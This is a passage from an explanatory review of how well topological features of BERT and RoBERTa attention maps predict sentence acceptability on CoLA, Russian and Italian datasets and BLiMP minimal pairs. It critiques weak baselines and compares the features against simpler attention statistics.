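The topological advantage also shrank from 0.034 to 0.004 as BERT trained for longer. This may be because the convolutional network acts as a second round of training on the labels, which helps most when BERT hasn't finished learning from them. The experiment doesn't show how well the classifier handles new sources, because the scores combine CoLA's in-domain and out-of-domain development sentences.

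### Larger models and Russian

Proskurina and colleagues kept the two kinds of sentences separate. They tested BERT and the large version of RoBERTa, a BERT-type model with 24 layers, in English and Russian. They again used logistic regression as the classifier, but on compressed features. The table gives the MCC on the development sets for the version that includes their two new features, chordality and the matching number.

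| Model and evaluation set | Frozen: baseline | Frozen: topological | Fine-tuned: baseline | Fine-tuned: topological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT, in-domain | 0.039 | 0.543 | 0.634 | 0.726 |
| English BERT, out-of-domain | 0.124 | 0.369 | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| English RoBERTa, in-domain | 0.317 | 0.604 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
| English RoBERTa, out-of-domain | 0.362 | 0.476 | 0.637 | 0.604 |
| Russian BERT, in-domain | 0.079 | 0.331 | 0.420 | 0.478 |
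| Russian BERT, out-of-domain | 0.112 | 0.270 | 0.438 | 0.440 |
| Russian RoBERTa, in-domain | 0.313 | 0.391 | 0.530 | 0.594 |
| Russian RoBERTa, out-of-domain | 0.241 | 0.358 | 0.530 | 0.558 |

Every frozen model gained on both in-domain and out-of-domain sentences. Among the fine-tuned models, English BERT gained 0.092 in-domain but lost 0.005 out-of-domain, while Russian BERT gained 0.058 in-domain and 0.002 out-of-domain.

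Russian RoBERTa is a partial exception, since it kept a gain of 0.028 on the machine-produced sentences. Without the two new features, the gain was 0.054. So the new features, which Proskurina and colleagues present as an improvement, made the fine-tuned model slightly better in-domain and slightly worse out-of-domain. They also lowered fine-tuned English RoBERTa's out-of-domain score from 0.620 to 0.604.

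Proskurina and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on held-out sentences. On CoLA's out-of-domain test set, the topological classifier lowered BERT's score from 0.509 to 0.469 and raised RoBERTa's from 0.608 to 0.616. Russian RoBERTa had gained from the features on the development set, but it scored 0.56 on machine-produced test sentences with or without them.

### Why the gains depend on the comparison

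The gains over frozen models look large partly because the baseline is weak. BERT computes its pooled vector from the final hidden state of [CLS], and pretraining used that vector to predict whether one passage followed another. There is little reason to expect the vector to encode whether a sentence is grammatical. The topological classifier, by contrast, uses attention maps from all 144 heads across 12 layers.

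The frozen BERT baseline is weak even compared with a much older system. In 2018, Warstadt and colleagues trained a classifier on a frozen LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word and was common before Transformers. The classifier, which used a summary of the hidden states at every word, scored 0.341 in-domain and 0.281 out-of-domain on CoLA's test sets, compared with 0.037 and 0.082 for the frozen BERT baselines. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the LSTM had also learned to tell real sentences from fake ones, which is close to judging acceptability. But BERT is unlikely to encode less grammar than this LSTM. More likely, the pooled vector misses most of what BERT encodes.

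The frozen English BERT of Proskurina and colleagues had an in-domain accuracy of only 62.6%, lower than it would have achieved by always answering "acceptable". That strategy alone therefore doesn't explain the baseline's near-zero scores, either.

Fine-tuning removes much of this weakness. The model judges sentences from the pooled vector, so training on acceptability labels moves the relevant information there and leaves less for the attention features to add. The large gains over frozen models therefore show that attention maps contain information missing from the pooled vector, but not that topology is a particularly good way to extract it. A better test would compare barcodes with simpler statistics of the same maps, as AlMarri did in 2026.

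The in-domain gains over fine-tuned models have a different problem, which is that Proskurina and colleagues chose their settings on the same in-domain development set they used to report the scores. They tried up to 200 compressed features in steps of 10, with three strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the classifier's weights small), and kept the best of the 60 combinations. The best of 60 scores on a few hundred sentences will usually be partly luck. They didn't choose the settings on the out-of-domain sentences, so those scores should be more reliable.

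A second analysis by Cherniavskii and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. They compressed the features of the fine-tuned English BERT to 100 and chose the settings using only training sentences. The in-domain score dropped from 0.725 to 0.632, which cut the gain over BERT from 0.145 to 0.052. The out-of-domain score barely changed, from 0.565 to 0.558. Compression could have caused some of the in-domain drop, so the drop doesn't measure the bias alone.

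The Italian scores also suggest that unfamiliar sources aren't the whole explanation. ItaCoLA's development and test sets come from the same publications, yet the fine-tuned BERT's gain fell from 0.246 on the development set to 0.042 on the test set. The fine-tuned XLM-R went from a gain of 0.286 to a loss of 0.036. You would expect such drops if the development sentences had influenced the choice of settings, though the scores alone can't prove that they did.

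Some of the baselines may also have had too little training. Trotta and colleagues fine-tuned an Italian BERT for 12 epochs and reached 0.603 on ItaCoLA's test set, averaged over ten runs. Cherniavskii and colleagues fine-tuned an Italian BERT for four epochs and reached 0.382, or 0.424 with the topological features. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, but the gap between their baselines is about five times the gain from topology. Together with the shrinking advantage in Perez and Reinauer's experiment, this suggests that longer training can raise scores as much as adding the features, or more.

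New sources still affect scores, including those of ordinary classifiers. Trotta and colleagues' Italian BERT fell from 0.603 to 0.198 on sentences from psycholinguistic experiments, where crowd workers instead of linguists made the judgements. The size of the drop on CoLA depends partly on which publications are in the out-of-domain set. When Warstadt and colleagues divided the publications in five other ways, the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores ranged from 0.162 to slightly below zero. The official division's gap of 0.125 is towards the high end. Other divisions might therefore show smaller losses for the topological features too, but these three studies didn't try any.

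### How the scores compare with other models

The topological classifiers weren't the best acceptability classifiers even when they were new. Trotta and colleagues report that two Transformer models from 2020, ALBERT and StructBERT, scored 69.1 and 69.2 on CoLA in GLUE, a set of language tests. They call these scores accuracies, but GLUE uses the MCC for CoLA, and an accuracy of 69% would be no better than always answering "acceptable". GLUE's test set also combines in-domain and out-of-domain sentences, so the closest comparison is Perez and Reinauer's best score of 0.595. In Russian, Mikhailov and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.54 overall on the test set, compared with 0.63 for people.

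Researchers now often test larger models by asking them whether a sentence is acceptable. *Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts* (2025) covers prompting and fine-tuning in English, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, with models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Prompting language models to judge acceptability has had mixed results. The largest InstructGPT model, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was close to chance on CoLA. Some later models also did poorly when asked for a yes-or-no judgement without examples, while smaller fine-tuned models did well. But GPT-4 and Llama 3 reliably separated grammatical from ungrammatical versions of two constructions that linguists use as evidence of syntactic structure, one of which is the word order of English questions.

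These models are all much older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence about what current models can do. Prompted models are also at a disadvantage on CoLA because they can't learn the conventions of its source publications from the training labels. Even a model that always agreed with the majority of Warstadt and colleagues' five students would have an MCC of only 0.713.

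## Do the features say more than simpler measures of attention?

A barcode classifier could do well on CoLA just because attention maps contain information about acceptability. If so, almost any sensible summary of the maps would also do well. AlMarri tested this in November 2026 by comparing H0 features with simpler statistics, and also proved what information from an attention map the features keep and discard.

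### Sentence length in the features

Because the finite H0 bars correspond to the edges of a spanning tree, a text of n tokens always has n − 1 of them. Knowing both the sum and the mean of their lengths is therefore enough to recover the number of tokens:

n = 1 + sum / mean

For "John sang beautifully", this gives 1 + 2.52 / 0.63 = 5 tokens, including [CLS] and [SEP]. AlMarri's features include both numbers in that ratio for every head, so the sentence's length can be computed from any of the 144 heads.

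This doesn't prove that the classifier uses sentence length, because logistic regression can't divide one feature by another. But sentence length can also affect each feature separately. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a sentence of n tokens, giving each token a weight of 1/n. All its bars then have length 1 − 1/n. CoLA's training sentences range from 4 to 47 tokens, so its mean bar length would range from 0.75 to 0.98, regardless of grammar. Few heads are perfectly even, but any head that spreads its attention widely will show some of this effect.

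There is also experimental evidence that some of the features reflect text length. In a 2021 study, Kushnareva and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a sentence's length from topological features, which worked for heads in the first layer and some later ones. Cherniavskii and colleagues compressed their features for fine-tuned English BERT to 100 combined ones, and one of the six that most influenced the classifier was in effect the number of tokens.

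But it had less than a tenth of the influence of the most important combined feature, which consisted mainly of the number of edges, the number of components and the average number of links per token, all from heads in the last layer. A classifier using only this top feature had an MCC of 0.609 in-domain and 0.482 out-of-domain, compared with 0.632 and 0.558 for all 100. Proskurina and colleagues also found that the average number of links per token was the most useful feature for English BERT. Computing this average only requires counting the weights above a cut-off, not persistent homology.

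Similarly, in a graph without filled triangles, the number of independent cycles equals the number of undirected edges minus tokens plus components, so a linear classifier that already has those three numbers gains nothing from the cycle count. The formula no longer holds once triangles are filled, so H1 bars from that kind of filtration can contain information that these counts miss.

### What the component bars lose

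The bars don't record which token is which, but AlMarri points out that shuffling a sentence's words can still change the bars, because BERT then computes a new attention map.

Averaging the two weights for each pair of tokens loses more information. AlMarri gives an example with three tokens, shown here with numbers filled in and rounded:

| From \ to | Even map: A | B | C | Circular map: A | B | C |
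|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

In the even map, every token attends equally to all three. In the circular map, A attends mostly to B, B to C, and C to A, with a weight of 0.53 in that direction and 0.13 in the other. The distance between two tokens is one minus the average of the weights in the two directions. That average is 0.33 for every pair in both maps, so every pair is 0.67 apart. Both maps therefore have two H0 bars of length 0.67, and all ten of AlMarri's numbers per head are identical.

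The maximum rule, which Cherniavskii and colleagues used, does separate these maps, because it puts the tokens of the circular map only 0.47 apart. But it gives the same distances for a circle running the other way, as does any rule that treats the two directions alike. This problem doesn't arise in a decoder, where one of the two weights is always zero.

### Four plain statistics

For comparison, AlMarri computed four averages for each head:

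- the entropy of a row, which is high when a token spreads its attention evenly
- the weight a token gives to itself
- the largest weight in a row
- the difference between the two weights of a pair, ignoring its sign

For "John sang beautifully", the four averages are about 1.1, 0.37, 0.54 and 0.12. The second uses the diagonal of the attention map, which has no effect on a barcode. The fourth is zero for the even map above and about 0.27 for the circular one, so it distinguishes these two maps, which the bars do not.

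The bars can also differ when these averages are the same. Suppose each of six tokens gives a weight of 0.5 to two others, and the attention is mutual. The tokens could form one ring of six or two separate triangles, and all four averages would be the same in both cases. But the ring has five bars of length 0.5, while the triangles have four bars of length 0.5 and one of length 1, because no attention connects the two triangles. H0 features are therefore plausibly useful, since they reflect whether strong links connect the whole sentence. The experiment tests whether that helps in practice.

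### The comparison on CoLA

AlMarri used a single BERT model, fine-tuned on CoLA for one epoch. Before training the classifiers, AlMarri removed duplicates and contradictory labels from the data. Twelve out-of-domain sentences and six in-domain ones matched sentences in the training set, so earlier scores on the full sets may be slightly too high. After cleaning, 8,517 training, 521 in-domain and 497 out-of-domain sentences remained.

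One logistic regression classifier used the 1,440 H0 features and another used the 576 plain statistics, both with the same fixed settings. AlMarri's protocol did not tune settings or select heads, so it avoids choosing settings on the sentences used for scoring. The table gives the MCC with its 95% interval.

| Classifier | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| H0 features | 0.585 (0.508 to 0.661) | 0.438 (0.352 to 0.519) |
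| Plain statistics | 0.639 (0.562 to 0.708) | 0.508 (0.425 to 0.583) |
| BERT itself | 0.599 (0.525 to 0.674) | 0.545 (0.464 to 0.623) |
| Sentence length only | 0 | 0 |

The plain statistics scored higher than the H0 features on both sets while using fewer than half as many numbers. They correctly classified about 12 more in-domain sentences and 15 more out-of-domain sentences.

The length-only classifier scored zero because it labelled every sentence acceptable. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so the classifier would predict "unacceptable" only if length were a strong clue. A weaker clue could still change the prediction for borderline sentences when a classifier combines length with other features. The zero score therefore doesn't rule out that the H0 classifier partly uses length.

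### How certain is the difference?

AlMarri estimated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of sentences from the evaluation set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the scores from 2,000 such samples. The intervals in the table overlap a good deal, but overlap is a poor test of whether two classifiers differ, because all the classifiers judged the same sentences. A paired comparison is better because it computes the difference between two classifiers' scores on each sample.

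On the out-of-domain sentences, the H0 features scored 0.107 below BERT (interval −0.174 to −0.041) and 0.070 below the plain statistics (interval −0.140 to 0.001, which only just includes zero). The in-domain differences were smaller, and both intervals included zero.

AlMarri also repeated the analysis without a few sentences whose text or label disagreed with CoLA's grammatical annotations. This removed only two out-of-domain sentences, but the interval for H0 against the plain statistics became −0.148 to −0.002, which excludes zero. Since two sentences can change whether the interval includes zero, it makes little sense to treat zero as a sharp dividing line. The H0 features probably do somewhat worse than the statistics on the out-of-domain set, and there is no sign that they do better.

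These intervals also assume that the sentences are independent of each other, which is doubtful. Sentences from one publication often illustrate the same construction and reflect the same linguist's judgements. The 497 out-of-domain sentences come from only six publications, and BERT's score varies greatly between them:

| Publication (CoLA's code) | Sentences | BERT's MCC |
|---|---|---|
| swb04 | 210 | 0.711 |
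| c-05 | 32 | 0.663 |
| s_97 | 55 | 0.607 |
| w_80 | 82 | 0.565 |
| j_71 | 42 | 0.291 |
| clc95 | 76 | 0.104 |

AlMarri therefore ran a second bootstrap for BERT that drew whole publications instead of single sentences. The interval around BERT's score of 0.545 widened from 0.464–0.623 to 0.290–0.673. Of the six publications, the one with the highest score also supplies 42% of the sentences, so the result depends heavily on how often it is drawn. About a third of the samples leave it out, while others include it two or three times. The in-domain interval widened much less, from 0.525–0.674 to 0.491–0.680, probably because those sentences come from more publications.

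Six publications are too few for a reliable interval, and AlMarri calls this analysis exploratory. But it suggests that any out-of-domain score on CoLA, including those in the earlier studies, depends heavily on which publications are in the set. AlMarri couldn't run the same check on the difference between the H0 features and the plain statistics, because the published records don't include those classifiers' predictions for individual sentences. AlMarri recalculated the scores of BERT and the length-only classifier from the records, but nobody can do the same for these two classifiers without those predictions.

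### What the comparison doesn't test

The result applies to one set of H0 features from one fine-tuned English model, with one training run per classifier. It doesn't cover frozen models, directed graphs, cycles or the combined feature sets that Cherniavskii and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues used.

Having more features may also have hurt the H0 classifier. Its ten numbers per head overlap heavily, and the fixed settings may have suited 576 features better than its 1,440. Cherniavskii and colleagues found that a classifier using only the mean bar length of each head roughly matched fine-tuned BERT on out-of-domain sentences. But they also used the maximum rule and trained BERT for longer, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

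AlMarri also didn't train a classifier on the H0 features and the plain statistics together. This is the most important gap, because the H0 features can score lower overall and still contain information that the statistics lack. If adding them to the statistics raised the score on new sentences, that would be good evidence that connectivity matters. The six-token example shows that this is possible in principle.

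Some evidence suggests that cycles can add information, but it comes from hidden states rather than attention maps. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) compares how H1 barcodes of hidden states change during training with changes in the same points' centre, total variance and mean pairwise distance. All four measures changed sharply at the start of training. The three simpler ones soon settled, while the H1 barcodes kept changing. H1 therefore captured something that the simpler measures didn't, although it may not be related to grammar.

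### Comparisons on other tasks

Kushnareva and colleagues made the closest earlier comparison in 2021, when they tested their three families of features separately on detecting machine-written text. The distances to attention patterns serve as a simple baseline because they involve no topology. The table gives accuracy in percent for three pairs of human and machine sources.

| Features | Web texts and GPT-2 Small | Amazon reviews and GPT-2 XL | News and GROVER |
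|---|---|---|---|
| Counts at fixed thresholds | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Barcode statistics | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Distances to patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |

The barcode statistics scored 0.7 to 1.2 points below the pattern distances on all three datasets. Combining all three feature families improved on the best single one by at most 0.8 points, so the families seem to contain much the same information. This fits AlMarri's result, although the task is different and the barcode statistics here include cycles.

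*Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* (Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev, 2023) used topological features to predict when a fine-tuned BERT would misjudge a CoLA sentence. The features predicted these errors better than BERT's output probabilities did, and better than the same method applied to its hidden states. But the paper has no baseline of plain attention statistics, and its feature set itself contains edge counts and pattern distances. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using attention maps than for using topology.

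Two studies of hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported, do include simpler attention measures, and their results are more favourable to topology. Both report the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Samaga and colleagues compared their layer-to-layer barcodes with the eigenvalues of the attention maps and of a related matrix, the graph Laplacian. In a decoder, an attention map is zero above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the weights on the diagonal. They are therefore very close to AlMarri's measure of how much tokens attend to themselves.

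| Model and question set | Attention eigenvalues | Laplacian eigenvalues | Persistence images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Open | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.730 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-Open | 0.694 | 0.693 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 0.535 | 0.539 | 0.641 |

On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, neither approach is clearly ahead. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the barcodes do much better. Some caution is needed, because Samaga and colleagues report the best of several runs, and 711 of the 817 answers had the same label. Their barcodes also follow links from layer to layer, so the lead may come from combining layers rather than from the topology of any one map.

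In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) used H0 bars to measure how strongly a model's answer is linked to its prompt. They proved that their score equals the length of a minimum spanning forest, the smallest total length of edges that connect every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. With Mistral-7B, the score reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.96 on five datasets. LLM-Check, which also uses attention maps, reached 0.49 to 0.60.

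However, Bazarova and colleagues' method uses labelled examples to pick at most ten heads, while LLM-Check treats all heads alike, so the choice of heads could explain much of the difference. A simple statistic might also do nearly as well on the same heads. Linking each token of the answer to the earlier token it attends to most always gives a valid forest, so the score can't exceed the total length of those links. That total depends only on the largest weight on an earlier token in each answer token's row.

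## Can the features pick the acceptable sentence of a pair?

A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. Researchers can test whether the features pick the acceptable sentence without using a classifier. Because the two sentences share most of their words and usually have the same length, topic and length can rarely explain a preference for one of them. Cherniavskii and colleagues ran this test with frozen BERT and RoBERTa models and reported human-level performance, but their best scores depend on labelled pairs that they used to choose attention heads.

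### The BLiMP pairs

The standard English collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 kinds of contrast and filled them automatically from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Each kind has 1,000 pairs, and together they cover 12 grammatical phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Sets | Acceptable sentence | Change that makes it unacceptable |
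|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves. | "herself" instead of "themselves" |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | "boasting" instead of "disturbing" |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | "himself" instead of "him" |
| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound to be a fish escaping. | "unable" instead of "bound" |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair. | "chairs" instead of "chair" |
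| Ellipsis | 2 | Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few. | "important" moved to the end |
| Filler-gap | 7 | Brett knew what many waiters find. | "that" instead of "what" |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke the unicycle. | "broken" instead of "broke" |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? | "bikes" moved to the end |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly tipped over. | "ever" instead of "clearly" |
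| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | "at most" instead of "fewer than" |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | "disgusts" instead of "disgust" |

Binding is about which noun a pronoun such as "himself" can refer to. In a filler-gap sentence, a question word stands for something missing later in the sentence, as "what" stands for the object of "find" in "What did she find?" An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. Negative polarity items are words such as "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar before them.

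A language model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. A GPT-type model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. BERT-type models can't do this directly, but *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute. This method hides each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens.

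About twenty people judged each of five pairs per set. Individual judgments matched BLiMP's labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority judgment matched 96.4% of them.

### Choosing by H0M

The simpler of the two topological rules uses H0M, the average length of a head's component bars. Cherniavskii and colleagues compute it for the same head on both sentences and choose the sentence with the lower value, whose tokens are held together by stronger links. They describe their rules as empirically defined, so the idea that acceptable sentences have stronger links comes from observation rather than a theory of attention.

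### Choosing by RTD

The other rule uses Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which compares the two attention graphs directly. The calculation for "Cheryl had trained Tara" and the unacceptable "Cheryl had murmured Tara" goes as follows:

1. Take one head's attention map for each sentence and turn the weights into distances with the maximum rule.
2. Match the tokens one to one, so that "trained" corresponds to "murmured".
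3. Raise the distance threshold and keep track of a shared graph, which contains an edge only once both sentences have it.
4. Start a bar when an edge in the "murmured" graph links two separate components of the shared graph. End the bar when those components join in the shared graph as well.
5. Add up the lengths of the bars.

In Cherniavskii and colleagues' example head, an edge at distance 0.47 links "murmured" to a component containing "Tara", the full stop, [CLS] and [SEP]. The corresponding edge for "trained" appears at 0.65. The resulting bar adds 0.65 − 0.47 = 0.18 to RTD(trained, murmured).

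RTD(trained, murmured) measures connections that form earlier in the "murmured" graph, and RTD(murmured, trained) measures those that form earlier in the "trained" graph. The rule chooses "trained" if the first number is smaller, so the bar of 0.18 favours the wrong sentence. The rule is right for this head only if the second number is larger overall.

Barannikov and colleagues originally designed RTD to compare the internal representations of neural networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that they average the two directions for that purpose, and *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) proposes a symmetric version. A symmetric measure would be useless for minimal pairs because it couldn't favour either sentence.

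The software computes RTD as the H1 barcode of a larger graph with two copies of each token. Each first copy is at distance 0 from every other first copy and from its own second copy. The distance between two second copies is the distance between their tokens in the "murmured" graph. The distance between a first copy and another token's second copy is the larger of the distances between those tokens in the "murmured" and "trained" graphs. An edge that is in the "murmured" graph but not yet in the "trained" graph closes a loop through the first copies, and the loop fills in once the "trained" graph has the edge too.

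This barcode also includes loops within the "murmured" graph that the shared graph lacks. If T is the total length of a graph's H0 bars and L(b) is the contribution of these extra loops, then

RTD(a, b) = T(shared) − T(b) + L(b)

T(shared) is the same in both directions, so it doesn't affect which number is smaller. Without the extra loops, the RTD rule would choose the sentence with the smaller T. If both sentences have the same number of tokens, that is also the sentence with the lower H0M. The two rules should therefore often agree. Consistent with this, Cherniavskii and colleagues found the same best head with both rules in 19 of 24 combinations of phenomenon and model.

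### Scores with frozen models

The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each method chose the acceptable sentence. Where several heads vote, the majority decides.

| Heads used | BERT, H0M | BERT, RTD | RoBERTa, H0M | RoBERTa, RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Best single head | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| Best head for each phenomenon | 81.7 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
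| Chosen group | 84.3 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

The best score, 88.9%, is slightly above the 88.6% for individual people and above RoBERTa's 85.4% with masked scoring. BERT's best topological score is 85.8%, compared with 84.2% for masked scoring.

The scores are much lower when all 144 heads vote. RoBERTa scores 74.3%, well below the 81.5% that GPT-2-large gets from sentence probability, and BERT scores 65.3%, below the 69.8% of an older LSTM. But a vote by all the heads is a harsh test, because there's no reason to expect most of them to respond to grammar.

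The best single RoBERTa head is more impressive, since its average bar length alone picks the acceptable sentence in 81.9% of pairs, about as many as GPT-2-large. This seems hard to explain unless that head's attention is connected to acceptability, although the connection may be indirect.

RTD adds little to H0M for its cost. Computing it for all of BLiMP took 15.7 hours, compared with 2.4 hours for H0M.

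### Strong and weak phenomena

The next table shows where RoBERTa's chosen group gains over masked scoring.

| Phenomenon | Masked scoring | RTD, all heads | RTD, chosen group | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 97.3 | 81.1 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | 83.5 | 66.6 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding | 77.8 | 76.8 | 86.9 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | 81.9 | 65.2 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
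| Determiner-noun agreement | 97.0 | 89.9 | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | 91.4 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap | 90.1 | 74.6 | 88.8 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | 96.2 | 63.3 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Island effects | 80.7 | 74.1 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity items | 81.0 | 63.2 | 94.2 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 69.8 | 56.9 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 91.9 | 74.9 | 92.7 | 90.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from quantifiers (14.4 points), negative polarity items (13.2) and binding (9.1). On seven of the twelve phenomena, the chosen group does slightly worse than masked scoring. Its lowest scores are for control and raising, islands, and argument structure, and it falls furthest behind people on argument structure.

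A high average for a phenomenon can hide opposite results within it. Warstadt and colleagues found that their models did well on filler-gap pairs where "that" was correct and badly on pairs where a question word was correct, which suggests a general preference for "that". Newer models have the same problem. In *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), seven recent decoder models averaged only 39.5% and 33.9% on the two sets where the question word is correct.

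Cherniavskii and colleagues don't give scores for individual sets, but their filler-gap average rules out such a collapse. An average of 88.8% over seven sets means that the error rates add up to 78.4 percentage points. Even if all the errors fell on those two sets, they would still average about 61%.

### Is this human-level performance?

The claim depends first on what counts as human level. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reanalysed the human judgements of 348 BLiMP pairs. One judge agreed with the majority of the remaining judges 86.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a panel of three and 93.4% for a panel of five. RoBERTa's score is therefore about the same as one crowd worker's.

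Some of the crowd workers' errors may have been guesses or slips. White and Arase asked three native speakers to judge original BLiMP pairs from 12 sets and let them answer "cannot decide". The speakers left up to 15% of answers undecided, depending on the group of sets, but when they chose a sentence, it was the intended one about 98% of the time.

The lead of 0.3 points over individual people is also doubtful. Weighting RoBERTa's twelve scores by the number of sets in each gives 88.3%, not the published 88.9%, though the same weighting reproduces the published totals for people and for masked scoring. An unweighted average gives RoBERTa 89.1% and people 89.2%. Individual people score slightly higher either way. In addition, the topological scores are the best of five runs.

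A bigger problem is that Cherniavskii and colleagues chose the heads using new labelled pairs generated with BLiMP's own program, up to 100 for each of the 67 sets. Their search started from single heads, added two at a time, and kept the groups whose votes became more accurate on these pairs. The final groups had 9 to 59 heads.

The search also chose one of two scoring rules for each head. Cherniavskii and colleagues don't explain the rules, but one may be the reverse of the other. In that case, the labels also determined whether stronger links counted as a sign of acceptability or an error.

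The baselines had no labelled pairs to learn from. Using labelled pairs to select heads raised RoBERTa's RTD score by about 14 points, but its lead over masked scoring is only about 3 points, so the lead could easily come from the labels instead of the topology. Cherniavskii and colleagues also didn't select heads with simpler attention measures, such as those that did at least as well as H0 features in AlMarri's test.

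The new pairs don't overlap with BLiMP's, so the chosen heads work on unseen sentences. But both sets come from the same templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) reports that these templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Heads that suit the templates may not detect the same errors in ordinary text.

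Templates can also reveal which sentence is acceptable through particular words. In some sets for negative polarity items, the unacceptable sentence is always the one with "ever". A head that reacts to "ever" would do well on those sets even if it didn't respond to whether the sentence contains a suitable negation. Labelled pairs would help a search find such heads, which might explain part of the large gain on this phenomenon. Testing the same heads on pairs where "ever" is correct would help show whether it does.

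Cherniavskii and colleagues acknowledge that their use of labels may conflict with BLiMP's purpose as an unsupervised test. They argue that they don't change any of the model's weights, and that a single extra example can give scores above 80%. The first point is true, but a probe also leaves the model's weights unchanged and still learns from labels.

The second point holds only for some phenomena. With one labelled pair per phenomenon, BERT scored 85% on irregular forms and 84% on determiner-noun agreement, below the 91.0% and 86.0% it scored using all 144 heads without selection. One labelled pair did help RoBERTa with anaphor agreement, raising its score to 90% from 81.1% with all heads. For quantifiers and negative polarity items, scores varied by 6 to 10 points depending on how many labelled pairs the search used.

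### Pairs with unequal numbers of tokens

The two sentences in a BLiMP pair have the same number of vocabulary entries, but their word counts can differ because an entry can be a phrase such as "drop by". BERT and RoBERTa may also split one sentence's words into more tokens than the other's. RTD can't directly compare sentences with different numbers of tokens, because it requires each token in one sentence to be matched with a token in the other.

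When the two sentences differ in token count, Cherniavskii and colleagues truncate the longer one, and they acknowledge that this may remove tokens that matter for the judgement. Truncation could also leave tokens mismatched. For example, if a model splits "boasting" into two tokens but keeps "disturbing" whole, matching by position would pair the second half of "boasting" with "Mark", and every later token would be off by one.

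H0M doesn't require matched tokens, but a difference in token count can still bias it. In heads that spread their attention widely, H0M rises with the number of tokens, so the rule would favour the shorter sentence regardless of grammar. This would raise the score if the unacceptable word is more often the one split into several tokens. Most BLiMP pairs have equal token counts, so the effect may be small, but Cherniavskii and colleagues don't report a separate score for those pairs.

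Split words affect masked scoring too. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that the original method inflates the scores of words outside the model's vocabulary, because the visible pieces of a word make the hidden piece easy to guess. Their version also hides the later pieces of the same word. They found that the choice of method changes BLiMP results, so the 85.4% baseline depends on the scoring method as well as on what RoBERTa knows.

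### What recent models score

Recent models have barely improved on BLiMP when scored by sentence probability. White and Arase tested seven base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Scores ranged from 78.4% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to 81.9% for Mistral-7B, about the same as GPT-2-large in 2019. In the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger model scored slightly lower than the smaller one.

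Sentence probability probably understates what these models know, because it also depends on how common the words are and how natural the sentence sounds. White and Arase generated new pairs from BLiMP's templates. They tested instruction-tuned models on them both by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences and by asking whether each sentence was acceptable and comparing the probabilities of "yes".

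| Instruction-tuned model | Sentence probability | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.2 | 87.2 |

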